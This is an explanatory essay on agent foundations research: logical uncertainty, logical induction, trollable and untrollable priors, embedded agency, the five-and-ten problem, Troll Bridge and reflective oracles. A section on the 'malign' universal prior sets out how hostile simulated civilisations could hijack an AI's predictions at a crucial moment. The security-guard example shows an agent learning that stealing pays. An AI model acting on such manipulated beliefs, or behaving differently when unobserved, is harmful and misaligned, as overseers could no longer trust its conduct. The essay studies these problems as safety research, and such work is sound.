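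Christiano had worked on logical uncertainty a few years earlier, but would now rather look for effective methods than for a clean theory. He wasn't sure that a clean theory existed. Researchers already had a mediocre theory, and it was no longer obvious to him what else they wanted to prove. It was much clearer that symbolic reasoning had to become more effective for practical AI systems to use it, and that improvement would be especially important if advanced AI arrived soon. He also expected researchers to learn more about the theory by working on effective methods than they would learn about the methods from the theory.

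These are good reasons to start with the practical problem, but they don't show that a theory is unnecessary. The difficulty in Christiano's proposal is deciding which inconsistencies matter and what kinds of evidence should count against a belief. A good theory of logical uncertainty would help answer both questions.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who later summarised the views of Christiano and MIRI, described a related worry at MIRI that if developers train a neural network to predict mathematical facts, their confusion about logical uncertainty remains, hidden inside whatever the network has learned. But Taylor also found that the two sides agreed it was important to work out how an agent can learn simple rules of reasoning that still work where it gets no quick feedback, as humans seem to do when they draw conclusions about distant galaxies. According to Taylor, Christiano supported theoretical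 work on this problem, though he would have approached it differently from MIRI.

### Dewey's estimates

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, put rough probabilities on the value of highly reliable agent design. This research programme at MIRI seeks a principled account of how an AI should reason and decide, and it includes logical uncertainty. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing ideal theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic.

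He gave the programme about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. His examples of such axioms included Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI hoped for much more than that.

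Dewey's other concern was that few AI researchers strongly supported the programme. Given both concerns, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research.

The lack of support is hard to interpret. Dewey thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward, even though it had won over few philosophers, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't think these fully explained AI researchers' low interest in the wider programme, mainly because Open Philanthropy's technical advisers understood the work well and still had doubts.

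Dewey was about 75% confident that it was more promising to train AI systems to reason as humans do, using demonstrations of human reasoning or people's approval of each step. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also check with them in unfamiliar situations. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that a system with only a vague understanding of humans would predict that they don't approve of being killed, so it doesn't have to imitate human judgement perfectly.

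However, people can only give useful approval to steps they can judge, so this approach has the same difficulty with hard statements that Christiano described. Dewey acknowledged that reliability might require logical uncertainty, or a prior that doesn't give influence to hostile agents. He thought this unlikely, but considered it the main way learning from humans might depend on parts of MIRI's programme. He recommended enough funding to continue the work at about its existing scale, partly because few others were likely to do it.

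Soares replied that MIRI expected an understanding of how an AI handles logical uncertainty to help developers make sure the AI's reasoning served their goals. He said MIRI wasn't studying the topic to prevent one particular failure. Soares compared early design mistakes to a decision made in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That decision still causes security flaws.

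Soares did not expect most serious design flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought the system would probably fail to work, or its developers would easily see that it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. This partly supports Dewey, who expected that if a lack of theory caused many problems, some would show up early enough for researchers to respond. Early warning is less reassuring, though, if developing the missing theory takes decades.

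Another participant suggested that even a partial theory can be useful, and gave the example of software in which several processes share data. Such programs often fail because two processes change the data at once or wait for each other forever. Engineers can state requirements in temporal logic, such as "a process that asks for access will eventually get it", and then check a design against them. Temporal logic doesn't tell them how to make the program fast or easy to use. A theory of logical uncertainty could similarly help with one part of an AI without describing the whole system, though nobody in the discussion could point to a case where it had done so.

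Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. Dai also noticed that all four of the technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another commenter replied that nobody outside MIRI seemed to know its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning.

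Christiano agreed that his ideas had received less scrutiny, but said they were easier to criticise because he was already writing code. He also argued that logical inductors, the predictors in MIRI's 2016 work, have reliability problems like those of machine learning. A trained network or an ideal predictor that has predicted well so far may still fail badly on a new kind of question. Christiano therefore wanted researchers to concentrate on problems common to both approaches. He suggested looking inside the predictors, searching for inputs that make them fail, or acting only when several of them agree. Dai thought that if Solomonoff induction had such problems, it was probably the wrong ideal, and researchers should look for a better one instead of adding patches.

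### Is reasoning more like momentum or fitness?

Dai's answer assumes that there is a better ideal to find. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations. Biologists find fitness indispensable, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its environment.

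One idea Ngo associated with this mindset is that evidence determines an objectively correct degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. That is close to what an ideal theory of logical uncertainty would provide. Ngo was sceptical, partly because reasoning is messy in humans, animals and neural networks.

One commenter supported Ngo with the example of matrix multiplication, in which a computer combines two square grids of numbers. The standard method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows, and is easy to explain. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is more complicated, and one that takes about n^2.4 is far more so. The best ways of reasoning might be just as hard to describe. But the correct answer has the same short definition whichever method a computer uses, and MIRI mainly wanted a similar definition of good reasoning.

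MIRI's work also doesn't depend on realism as much as Ngo's contrast suggests. Demski, a MIRI researcher, doubted that there is a "true rationality out there in the world". He studied these questions anyway because he was still confused about them and thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while that confusion remained.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that supporters and critics often had different arguments in mind. They distinguish four:

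| Argument | What the research would provide | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful understanding | It might speed up dangerous AI more than it helps with safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which alignment is hopeless | Other research can also clarify concepts, and clearer concepts may not be enough |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one AI that people understand | There may be no such theory, or it may not help with real systems |
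| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | There may be no such theory, or it may not help with real systems |

Rice and Manheim interpret Christiano as doubting that a precise theory exists, and Dewey as doubting that one would be enough to help. They also suggest that some critics, including Dewey, seem to attribute the prediction argument to MIRI, although Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made it. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, defends it.

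If developers aligned a very capable system without a theory, that would refute the claim that alignment is hopeless without one. It would not refute the claim that a theory is incidentally useful, because a theory might have made the work easier or safer. A system that is just very good at mathematics is weaker evidence, since it could be capable without being aligned.

The dispute about evidence continued with Altair (2025), who in *Agent foundations* describes the research as an attempt to understand agents mainly through mathematics, and finds it hard to think of relevant experiments. A critic replied that theories of agency can be tested on people and current AI models, and that there is little reason to trust a theory about future systems if it has no implications for either. Altair compared the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had built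 a modern computer. The critic thought computation might be a rare case of an intuitive idea that turned out to have a neat mathematical form. After more than three years of work, Altair had no theory that made strong enough claims to test, but intended to apply one to real systems eventually.

In the same discussion, Ngo reported having changed position "dramatically" and now endorsing something very close to realism about rationality. The comment doesn't explain what prompted the change, so it gives others little reason to change their minds too.

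Cole Wyeth gave a more concrete example. Wyeth had predicted that large language models would approximate the predictions of Solomonoff induction reasonably well without extra training for the task, and they apparently did. Dewey had said in 2017 that applying ideal theories to current AI systems was the thing most likely to make him more optimistic. Wyeth's result is a modest example of this, and Wyeth described the connection as very loose. To use the theory for safety, developers would also need to be able to work out from it when a model's predictions were likely to be wrong.

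## Logical induction and the choice of a prior over computations, from 2016

The most substantial result of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty is the 2016 theory of logical induction. As in the earlier example of the two tickets, a reasoner's probability for a statement is its price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets new prices every day and has to buy and sell at them, while a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a public list.

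Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader who buys one ticket a day. Once the theorem is on the list, each new ticket pays $1 at once, so the trader risks only a fixed sum and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits a market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit and its possible gains do not. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

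This also constrains the prices of statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents and be sure that together they are worth at least $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute suitable prices. Each day their algorithm merges a growing number of traders into one, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the merged trader can make almost no money. Such prices exist because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. For example, a trader might bet on the statement "my price today is below 50 cents". If it bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price, no price would be stable. If it instead buys less and less as the price nears 50 cents and then gradually starts to sell, there is a price at which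 it does neither.

### What the theory supplied

A logical inductor's prices are coherent in the limit. Each price converges, since a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents would let a trader earn 20 cents on every swing. The prices of theorems approach $1, and those of refutable statements approach $0. These two limits are easy to achieve, because a reasoner could give every statement probability 0 until it found a proof.

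The results about patterns are more useful. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the program runs so slowly that its output for input n won't be available until long after day n. A logical inductor will learn to assign, by day n, a probability close to 1 to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. Its probabilities for the three outputs will also add up to nearly 1, even if it cannot predict which is correct. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it will assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. Hacking's 1967 proposal left open what a reasoner should believe before it finds a proof, and these results partly answer that question.

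A logical inductor also learns what its own current probabilities are, to within a small error, and learns to trust its later ones. If it learns only that it will give φ more than 80% on some later day, it should give φ roughly 80% or more now. This was the computable self-trust that Yudkowsky had wanted, though not yet in a self-modifying agent. Trusting its own future probabilities also doesn't help an agent tell whether a successor has the right goals.

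Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties researchers have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is fairly good evidence that they found a natural definition. The properties they did not achieve include efficiency and sensible answers to questions about impossible situations. An agent needs such answers when it compares actions its program will not take.

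### No guarantee for any particular day

If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a limited profit from that one day. A developer therefore can't conclude that today's probabilities are sensible just because a logical inductor produced them.

There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to come close to $1. Much as with *Inductive Coherence*, the calculation would reveal which statements have proofs, and no algorithm can do that.

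Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and, like Christiano's game between two learners, can't direct them to the questions people care about.

### Acting on the prices

A natural way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it estimate how good the outcome of each action will be and choose the action with the highest estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) shows that this can fail even in a choice between $5 and $10, which the agent values at 0.5 and 1.

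Suppose one trader holds most of the market's money. It bets that the agent will get 0.5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The market cancels each bet if the agent takes the other option. The agent sees the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5, and the market cancels its false bet about the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets the next day.

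One remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, say 1% of the time, so that false bets lose money. But trying a disastrous action even 1% of the time could be fatal for an agent that makes many decisions. Random trials can also lead the agent to learn a worse policy when its reward depends on predictions about it. In Garrabrant's example, the agent gets 5 or 10 points for its choice, plus 100 times the probability the market assigned to it choosing the 5. An agent that chooses the 5 on 99% of days averages about 104 points, and one that chooses the 10 on 99% of days averages about 11. But the market can't predict which days will have random trials, so its prediction is no different on those days. On any given day, choosing the 10 therefore earns 5 points more than choosing the 5. The agent learns to choose the 10 and averages about 11 points.

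For the same reason, such an agent would learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that was trying to imitate it. Logical induction gives the agent usable probabilities for both of its possible outputs, as Soares had wanted, but this is not enough to make it cooperate.

In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat accepted that proof-based methods can solve the simple choice between $5 and $10. He thought new ideas would be needed when an agent has too little time to prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalise from experience.

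Garrabrant's other obstacle affects updateless decisions. Suppose the agent knows a random bit that a much more powerful predictor doesn't yet know. The agent again chooses between 5 and 10 points. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets up to 100 points, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent would have chosen the 5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to choose the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, which averages 57.5 points. But an agent that looks at the bit before deciding never has a reason to choose the 5. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win, and if it is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0. It therefore always chooses the 10 and averages about 10 points.

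People face a similar choice when they keep a secret. If someone refuses to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, their refusal doesn't reveal whether they have a secret.

A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by using its prior, the beliefs it held before it saw the bit, to choose a policy. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its prices on day 100 result from 100 days of trading, and one can't get them by applying Bayes' theorem to its prices on day 1.

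### Which day's beliefs to use

A designer could instead choose a day and have the agent use that day's prices for all its policies. In the π version of counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy if the agent gives the digit more than about a 1% chance of being odd. On day 2, the price of "odd" might be zero or 90 cents for no good reason. By a late enough day, the inductor has learned that the digit is 8, so the price is close to zero and the agent refuses to pay. On some day in between, the inductor may have learned that about half of all digits are odd without having calculated this one.

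That day would suit this bet but might not suit others. The agent may need much longer to learn enough about engineering or negotiation to choose a good policy, and by then it will know the digit. It also can't safely choose the day itself after learning the digit, because it would then prefer a day whose prices would lead it to refuse.

*Universal Inductors*, a post written soon after the 2016 paper, proposes starting with a logical inductor that assumes no axioms and conditioning it on the chosen axioms. The aim was a version of Dai's theory that was updateless about logic. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this approach provides the wrong kind of uncertainty. The inductor's uncertainty is about which axioms hold, but the agent needs to be uncertain about what a program will output given the axioms it accepts. With enough time, an inductor that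 is uncertain about the axioms of arithmetic will still be certain what they imply about a digit of π.

### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

Another approach is to find a Bayesian prior over mathematical statements. An agent could update this prior when it proved something and return to the original when choosing a policy. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) describes a serious weakness in such priors.

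Suppose a reasoner gives A a probability of 1/2 and does the same for B₁, B₂ and B₃, treating all four as independent. Somebody shows it a proof that A implies B₁. This rules out the case in which A is true and B₁ is false, which had a probability of 1/4. A is true in 1/4 of the remaining 3/4, so its probability falls to 1/3. More theorems of this kind reduce it further:

| Theorems shown so far | Remaining weight on A | Remaining weight on not A | Probability of A |
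|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A implies B₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A implies B₁ and B₂ | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| A implies B₁, B₂ and B₃ | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/9 |

Ten such theorems would reduce the probability to 1/1,025, yet they may be no evidence against A. If B₁ is itself a theorem, "A implies B₁" holds whether or not A is true.

A similar trick works on any computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability 0. No algorithm can separate all theorems from all refutable statements. But if the reasoner, given A, considered every theorem more likely than not, and therefore every refutable statement less likely than not, an algorithm could separate them by computing the reasoner's probabilities. So there is always some theorem to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most 50%, given A. Showing the reasoner that A implies this theorem at least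 halves the odds of A.

To raise the probability again, the troll can prove that C implies A, where C is a false statement the reasoner hasn't yet ruled out. Three well-chosen theorems of this kind would raise the probability of A from 1/9 back to 1/2. As long as A remains unsettled, the troll can keep moving this probability up and down without telling the reasoner anything false.

It can be reasonable to doubt a statement because of its surprising consequences. For example, the axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original, and someone who learns this may doubt the axiom. But a reasoner that responds this way to every such theorem will end up believing whatever the person choosing the theorems wants.

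Demski was more worried that a reasoner would mislead itself by looking for proofs in an unlucky order. Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner should consider how the theorems were chosen, much as one would draw different conclusions from coloured balls picked at random than from balls that someone had selected. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* argues that manipulation is still fairly easy, and that the troll can use weaker theorems. If each theorem reduces the odds of A by only 10%, 22 of them will reduce the odds to about a tenth of their original value.

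Logical inductors can't be trolled in this way, but they don't update by Bayes' theorem. Demski thought an agent that revised its mathematical beliefs by another rule would want to rewrite itself to use Bayesian updates, and that this change would make it easier to manipulate. A Bayesian prior that resisted trolls would remove this conflict.

Eisenstat found such a prior, which Demski set out in *An Untrollable Mathematician* and its cartoon version, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). The prior treats mathematics as a sequence of statements drawn at random from a fixed distribution μ that gives every statement a nonzero probability. It skips any statement that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of a statement is the chance that it eventually appears in the sequence. When the reasoner sees a proof of a statement, it updates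 both on the statement being true and on its having come next.

For example, suppose μ gives 5% each to A and "not A", and 1% each to B₁, B₂, B₃ and their negations, and we ignore all other statements. A starts with a probability of 1/2. Learning that A implies B₁ lowers this to 46%, because drawing "not B₁" would now refute A, while drawing B₁ would satisfy the implication whether or not A is true. Learning that A also implies B₂, and then B₃, lowers it to 42% and 39%, compared with 20% and 11% under the simpler prior.

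The troll can keep adding implications, but A always has at least a 5% chance of being the next announcement, so the probability of A can't fall below 5%. For the same reason, it can't rise above 95%. The reasoner's probabilities also converge to values that depend on which theorems it eventually sees, but not on their order.

A commenter pointed out that the protection is weak for most statements. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 20 statements can have 5% each, and a troll can still push nearly all the others close to 0 or 1. The prior also doesn't learn that statements of a certain kind tend to be true, because it models every new announcement as a draw from the same fixed distribution. Demski still considered logical induction the gold standard for logical uncertainty. An updateless agent could return to Eisenstat's prior, but would be relying on a reasoner that had learned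 very little about mathematics.

### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Some of a prior's hypotheses might also contain agents that want to manipulate whoever uses the prior. The universal prior used in Solomonoff induction halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the other's weight. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the limit, a logical inductor assigns any sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior assigns it. Problems with the universal prior may therefore also affect logical inductors.

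According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign", and Mark Xu later went through the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose an AI uses the prior to predict what its camera will record. The argument is roughly this:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and in some of these universes intelligent life evolves and spreads.
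2. A civilisation in one of them works out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and wants to influence them.
3. It makes some easily read part of its own universe reproduce the camera's data so far.
4. A program that simulates this universe and reads off that part predicts the camera correctly, so it keeps its weight.
5. At a crucial moment the civilisation changes the output, and with it the AI's predictions.

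The honest program has to simulate the AI's own universe and then specify where the camera is, which may take many bits. About five years later, in the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano described how the civilisation could make its data easier to locate by arranging star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, controlling the highest-energy events in its universe, or building vast numbers of cameras. Even a 1% probability that it did this would add only about 7 bits to the hypothesis.

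His critic in that discussion objected that the civilisation can't tell from inside its universe how the program produces its output. If the program has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, there are about 10^38 combinations, and intelligence doesn't help anyone guess without evidence. Christiano replied that very few output rules would read one particular camera either, and that the civilisation could ignore the rules nobody can influence and target many of the rest at once. This reasonably answers the claim that the civilisation's efforts would be useless. But whether the hostile programs outweigh the honest one depends on how common each kind of output rule is, and neither of them calculated that.

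*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) starts from the objection that nobody is attacking the prior, because if good reasoning suggests we are in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too. The post partly gives up this objection because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Before any data arrive, its prior allows for observations from anywhere, such as the inside of a star. A hypothesis about a civilisation that targets decision-makers has an advantage because it helps explain why the data come from a decision-maker.

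Dai added that such a civilisation might run a trillion simulations of the same planet. If each had about as much weight as the real planet, the simulations would dominate the predictions. However, the civilisation's universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis would also lose weight whenever a crucial moment passed without interference. The post concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and that the question may be academic.

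One commenter thought that restricting the prior to short, fast programs would keep its main guarantee, which limits its total error to roughly the length in bits of the best program. Another replied that a hostile program could delay a false prediction for any length of time. Each time the AI is 99.9% sure of something false, it adds about 10 bits of error, so if the best program is 500 bits long, the guarantee allows about 50 such mistakes, and one might be enough to cause a disaster.

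Another participant suggested that an agent could refuse to be influenced by simulators, which would remove their reason to simulate it. But hostile hypotheses are part of the agent's beliefs about the world, not a separate list, and it needs beliefs before it can choose what to ignore. An updateless agent may be especially vulnerable, because it judges its policies by its original prior and can keep giving weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

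When someone asked whether Garrabrant's wealthy trader was a realistic problem, Eisenstat called the question difficult but said he expected such worst cases to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, partly because of the universal prior.

### How much to update on mathematics

An agent could update on some theorems and not others, rather than on all or none. It can have reason not to update even when nobody is trying to predict or manipulate it. Suppose an agent gives X a probability of 50% and has a calculator that is right 90% of the time. If the calculator outputs "true" for X, the agent should be 90% sure of X. But an evidential agent may also treat its choice as determining what all its copies with the same reading do. Nine times as many copies get this reading if X is true as if X is false. If the agent updates to odds of 9 to 1 and then also counts the copies, it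 will bet as if the odds were 81 to 1. An updateless agent avoids this by starting from even odds and counting the calculator's evidence once.

*UDT1.01*, a series of posts from 2024, tries to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains that the agent adds up an action's ordinary effects, its apparent effects on the past, and its effects on situations that didn't arise. The agent defers to the beliefs of an earlier version of itself when estimating these effects, and it also allows for that version's expectation that its later self would make mistakes. If the last two kinds of effects are rare and the agent limits how much it will sacrifice for them, the ordinary effects will usually determine what it does.

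This compromise is appealing because most of an AI's decisions don't involve predictors or impossible worlds. The agent still needs an earlier self that knew enough to choose well but hadn't yet learned the fact in question. As of 2025, Demski and colleagues had not solved this problem.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, proposes logical induction for a problem where the agent does want to update. Critch's programs cooperate if each can prove that the other will, but a program that runs out of time before it finds a proof has no estimate of how likely the other is to cooperate. A logical inductor would give it a probability and revise this as new theorems were proved. This would help it predict the other program, but it would still have to decide what to do. If the other program is also predicting it, Garrabrant's example applies, and an agent that learns from random trials may defect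 against an opponent that would have copied its cooperation.

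## Agents that predict themselves, from 2018

An agent that plans ahead has to predict its own later actions as well as those of other programs. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that existing theories of rational choice fail when an agent does this. They first published the argument in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts.

### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters: Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, so his only uncertainty is which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The ideal agent AIXI resembles Alexei. It considers every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI itself, so its hypotheses never include a world that contains an agent exactly like it.

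Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of her world and smaller than it. Her memory can't hold a complete description of the world, because that would have to include a complete description of her memory and everything else. This undermines many guarantees of Bayesian learning, which assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Sooner or later heads will be ten ahead, and the learner will be 99.9% sure of the second hypothesis. Later, tails will be ten ahead and it will be just as sure of the first, and it will keep swinging between the two forever.

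Emmy might instead know something shorter, such as the exact laws of physics and how the universe began, but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. She is then logically uncertain about almost everything, including her own behaviour. She may not be able to work out what she will do even by reading her own source code. If she tried to find out by simulating herself to the end, the simulated Emmy would start a simulation too, and none of them would ever reach a decision.

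A prediction can also change the thing it is about. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map will be accurate. Conversely, if an agent tends to do whatever a predictor says it will do, the predictor can steer it by choosing which prediction to announce.

### The five-and-ten problem

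Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code is already certain which bill it will take. Like the agent that was certain it would defect, it can't evaluate the alternative, because any probability conditional on taking the other bill is 0/0. If it is going to take the $5, it can't discover that this is a mistake.

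An agent that uses proofs always gets an answer, but it can be the wrong one. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If a long search turns up nothing, it takes the $10. It keeps the bill it takes. This agent can end up with $5, although one would expect it to end up with $10. To see why, let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

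1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find.
2. The agent finds it and, because 5 is more than 0, takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10. A false statement implies anything, so "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. The agent's proof system can establish line 5 for itself, because the argument relies only on the code of the agent and its world.
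7. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
8. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. S is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since a long search led the agent to the proof.

This agent may seem rigged, because only a proof in favour of the $5 can change its choice. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the action that is better according to the first proof it finds. It would take the $10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But suppose someone replaces the program that pays out the money with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse. The correct proof gets longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it bypasses the details of that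 program. The agent may then find the spurious proof first. This case is more worrying, because the consequences of most real decisions are hard to analyse.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may find it strange to imagine taking the $5, and may even think they would have to be blind to do it. They still know that taking the $5 would leave them with less money.

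### Troll Bridge

One remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action takes that action at once. If its proof system is consistent, the agent can then never prove which action it will take, which rules out spurious proofs like the one above.

*Troll Bridge*, a post presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats agents with this kind of protection. An agent wants to get across a stream. It gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, leaving the agent with −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent. Hardly anyone believes it is, so crossing the bridge looks like a good idea.

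The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. Let R be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose R has a proof and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for something the agent really does, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
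5. So if R has a proof, R is true, and by Löb's theorem R has a proof.

The agent finds this proof and wades. It can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so avoiding the bridge is understandable. But it is strangely certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty if the agent is certain of everything it can prove. Suppose the agent takes the action with the higher expected value, except that it crosses at once if it ever gives crossing a probability of 0. This exception is another form of the chicken rule, and the troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent could prove that crossing gives −10, it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing gives −10 would therefore make the claim true,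 so by Löb's theorem the agent can again prove it. An agent that sees a 1% chance of an explosion should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8 points, but this agent never weighs the risk, and it would refuse to cross even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

This can happen to any agent that believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one, even if it isn't logically omniscient. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent based on logical induction might cross safely many times, earning 10 points each time, and then stop when it discovers the proof. The post leaves out the derivation for this case, which is the most relevant one for bounded reasoners. Löb's theorem in its usual form is about everything a system can prove, while an agent with limited time finds only some of those proofs. Critch's work on the prisoner's dilemma shows that a similar argument can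 work for bounded programs, but someone would have to check that it works for this agent too.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and so that arithmetic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. The post's author replied that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to without assuming that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move because it looks insane, even though it looks that way only because the player avoids it. The advice is sensible for ordinary decisions, though the author admits that it wouldn't get the agent across the bridge.

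Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common. The post suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might solve both problems, or that Troll Bridge may be too hard.

### Acting at random

An agent can also learn what its options lead to by occasionally acting at random. This has the drawbacks that Garrabrant described in 2017, and it works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to act at random. If it can, it may treat the random trials as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

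An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from unpredictable trials. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that happens only in a rare random trial, and may see no point in punishing it, so the agent learns that it gains by stealing. If it then makes stealing its normal policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and hire someone else.

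In the version of Troll Bridge for agents like this, the troll counts randomness as a bad reason to cross, so every random crossing ends in an explosion. A typical reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards and proves nothing, might never learn to cross. But if it starts out optimistic enough, it will cross deliberately, get 10 points and keep crossing. The agent that reasons logically refuses to cross however optimistic it was at first. *Troll Bridge* therefore treats ordinary reinforcement learning systems as outside the problem, so we can learn little about them from the puzzle.

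### Reflective oracles

None of these remedies gives an agent correct predictions of its own behaviour. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that would. In computer science, an oracle is a device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can't answer all such questions about programs that consult it, so answering them takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it, where each question is whether a certain program outputs 1 with a probability above some number.

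*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* illustrates this with a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. The oracle therefore answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

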